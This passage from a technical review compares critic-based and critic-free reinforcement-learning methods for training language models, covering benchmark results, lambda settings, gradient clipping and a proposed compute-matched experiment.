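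The second problem is how the optimiser clips gradients. The critic's new output layer had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates, so clipping also shrank the updates to the rest of the network. Shen and colleagues gave the output layer smaller starting values, which reduced the early error. They also raised the clipping limit from 1 to 10, which cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final error stayed the same.

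With these changes, their method, S3AC, did better than the critic-free alternatives at both sizes. In the table, GRPO-X is the modern GRPO variant, and REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean reward of the batch.

| Model | Responses per prompt | S3AC | Best critic-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, seven benchmarks | 8 | 80.5% | 76.4% (GRPO-X) |
| 35 billion parameters, seven benchmarks | 1 | 80.9% | 70.4% (REINFORCE++) |
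| 397 billion parameters, five benchmarks | 8 | 87.3% | 85.1% (GRPO-X) |

With one response per prompt, both critic-free methods tested improved at first and then got worse, while S3AC kept most of its gains. Neither critic-free method had a separate baseline for each prompt, so the comparison does not show whether a critic is better than a running estimate for each prompt.

Token-level credit also does not explain all of the 4.1-point gain with groups of eight. At 35 billion parameters, S3AC used the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty before generating responses. With random prompts, it scored 79.0%, 2.6 points above GRPO-X. The 397-billion-parameter run used random prompts, so its 2.2-point lead is a better measure of what the critic adds. The report on S3AC gives no estimate of how much results vary between training runs, and GRPO-X did not get the extra 27% to 40% of time.

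### Relying on the critic instead of the reward

Most of these experiments used $\lambda = 1$, which prevents the critic's errors from biasing the gradient but leaves in the randomness of the final reward. A more accurate critic might justify a lower $\lambda$. On Reasoning Gym, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99989 improved results with both of Venkatraman and colleagues' critics. At that setting, the final reward still has a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. Many earlier comparisons tested only 1 and much lower values, such as 0.95, so they could easily have missed improvements from values just below 1.

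Manvi and colleagues set $\lambda = 0$, where a token's advantage is just the change in the critic's prediction. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,024 new responses to mathematics problems, using a critic they had trained beforehand and kept fixed.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3% | 78.9% |
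| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, critic with other responses, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, critic with other responses, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.3% | 84.7% |

This is the strongest evidence that an accurate critic can do more than reduce noise. Manvi and colleagues say the result at $\lambda = 0.99$ is weaker because that setting relies mostly on the final reward. That can't be right for long responses, because 1,000 tokens before the end the reward's weight is only 0.00004. More likely, $\lambda = 0.99$ spreads each change in the critic's prediction over roughly the 100 tokens before it, so the tokens that caused the change get less of the credit.

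The result does not show that the method needs less computation overall. The critic had already been trained on 32 responses to each prompt in three datasets, whereas GRPO used only the 1,024 new responses. It is also unknown whether the critic would stay accurate over a long run in which the policy changes substantially.

### Whether the backward pass already assigns credit

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that training without a critic works well because it already carries a signal like that of a value function. During each update, backpropagation carries the gradient from each token through attention to the internal states at earlier positions. If every step of generation were differentiable, this signal would on average equal the gradient of the value function with respect to those states.

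Because language models choose discrete tokens, the backward pass captures an earlier state's influence through attention but not through the token that the policy chose. The paper bounds the missing part by a constant times $\sqrt{H/\log|\mathcal V|}$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy at that position and $|\mathcal V|$ is its vocabulary size. The missing part is therefore small where the policy is almost certain of the next token.

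But credit assignment matters most where the policy has a real choice, which is also where the bound is loosest. A wrong sign in a proof affects the final reward mainly through the later text that builds on it, and the backward pass leaves out that path. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response, so it still penalises the correct steps in a failed proof. A simpler explanation for its success is that those steps also appear in successful proofs, so the errors average out over many responses.

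Asadulaev and colleagues trained 20 checkpoints of the open 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 to copy a label from the prompt, using the probability of the right label as the reward. Their measure of signal strength and room for improvement had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the gain from training. This suggests that the measure may help developers decide when to start reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't settle whether a learned value function is worthwhile, however, because a task with a one-token answer can't test how well training assigns credit within a long response.

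### What developers use

Shen and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Intern-S2-Preview as examples of reinforcement learning without a critic. They list two research systems as exceptions, SAO and CompactionRL, which use PPO to train large models with one response per prompt. CompactionRL is for agents whose tasks are so long that they have to condense their earlier context.

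This is weak evidence about which approach is better. Developers may avoid critics because critics are harder to build and tune, even if a good one would improve results. The examples also come from developers who publish their methods, and they involve reasoning tasks where answers are checked.

### Which tasks could justify a critic

For short, single replies trained on human preferences, the evidence favours sampling several responses over learning a critic. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, where replies had only a few dozen tokens, RLOO outperformed a critic with $\lambda = 1$. A critic has little room to improve credit assignment in such short replies, and subtracting the mean reward of a few other responses removes the reward model's arbitrary constant for each prompt. But those experiments predate the recent improvements to critics.

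On long reasoning tasks, methods with good critics have scored about 1 to 4 points higher than GRPO after the same number of training steps, but they use more compute. The case for a critic is strongest in tasks with several turns, where early choices can affect many later ones and generating a whole group of attempts may be slow or impossible. For example, a conversation with a real user can't be repeated eight times under the same conditions.

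Preference training would also change how developers should evaluate a critic. Suppose the arbitrary constant that the reward model adds to each prompt's scores has a variance of 4 across prompts, while scores within each prompt have a variance of 1. A critic that learned only the constants would have an explained variance of 0.8 over the whole batch, even though subtracting each group's mean removes those constants without a critic. Developers should therefore calculate explained variance within each prompt's group.

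A decisive experiment would give every method the same number of GPU-hours, including the time for pretraining critics and tuning settings. With the same reward model trained on human preferences, it would compare:

- a leave-one-out baseline with four to eight responses per prompt
- an ordinary critic with one response per prompt and correspondingly more prompts
- a critic that receives the other responses in the group and their scores
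- the same critic, but with its prediction at the start of the response as the baseline for every token.

Comparing the last two would isolate the benefit of token-level credit. If the critic helps only by estimating the value of the prompt, both versions should perform equally well. If it helps by identifying good and bad steps, the version with a separate prediction for each token should have a larger advantage as responses get longer.

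Developers would need to run this comparison on short replies and long conversations, train with each method several times, and compare policies at a similar KL divergence from the reference policy. People, not the reward model, should judge the final responses. With 1,000 human comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so detecting a gain as small as the gains on mathematics would take several thousand comparisons.
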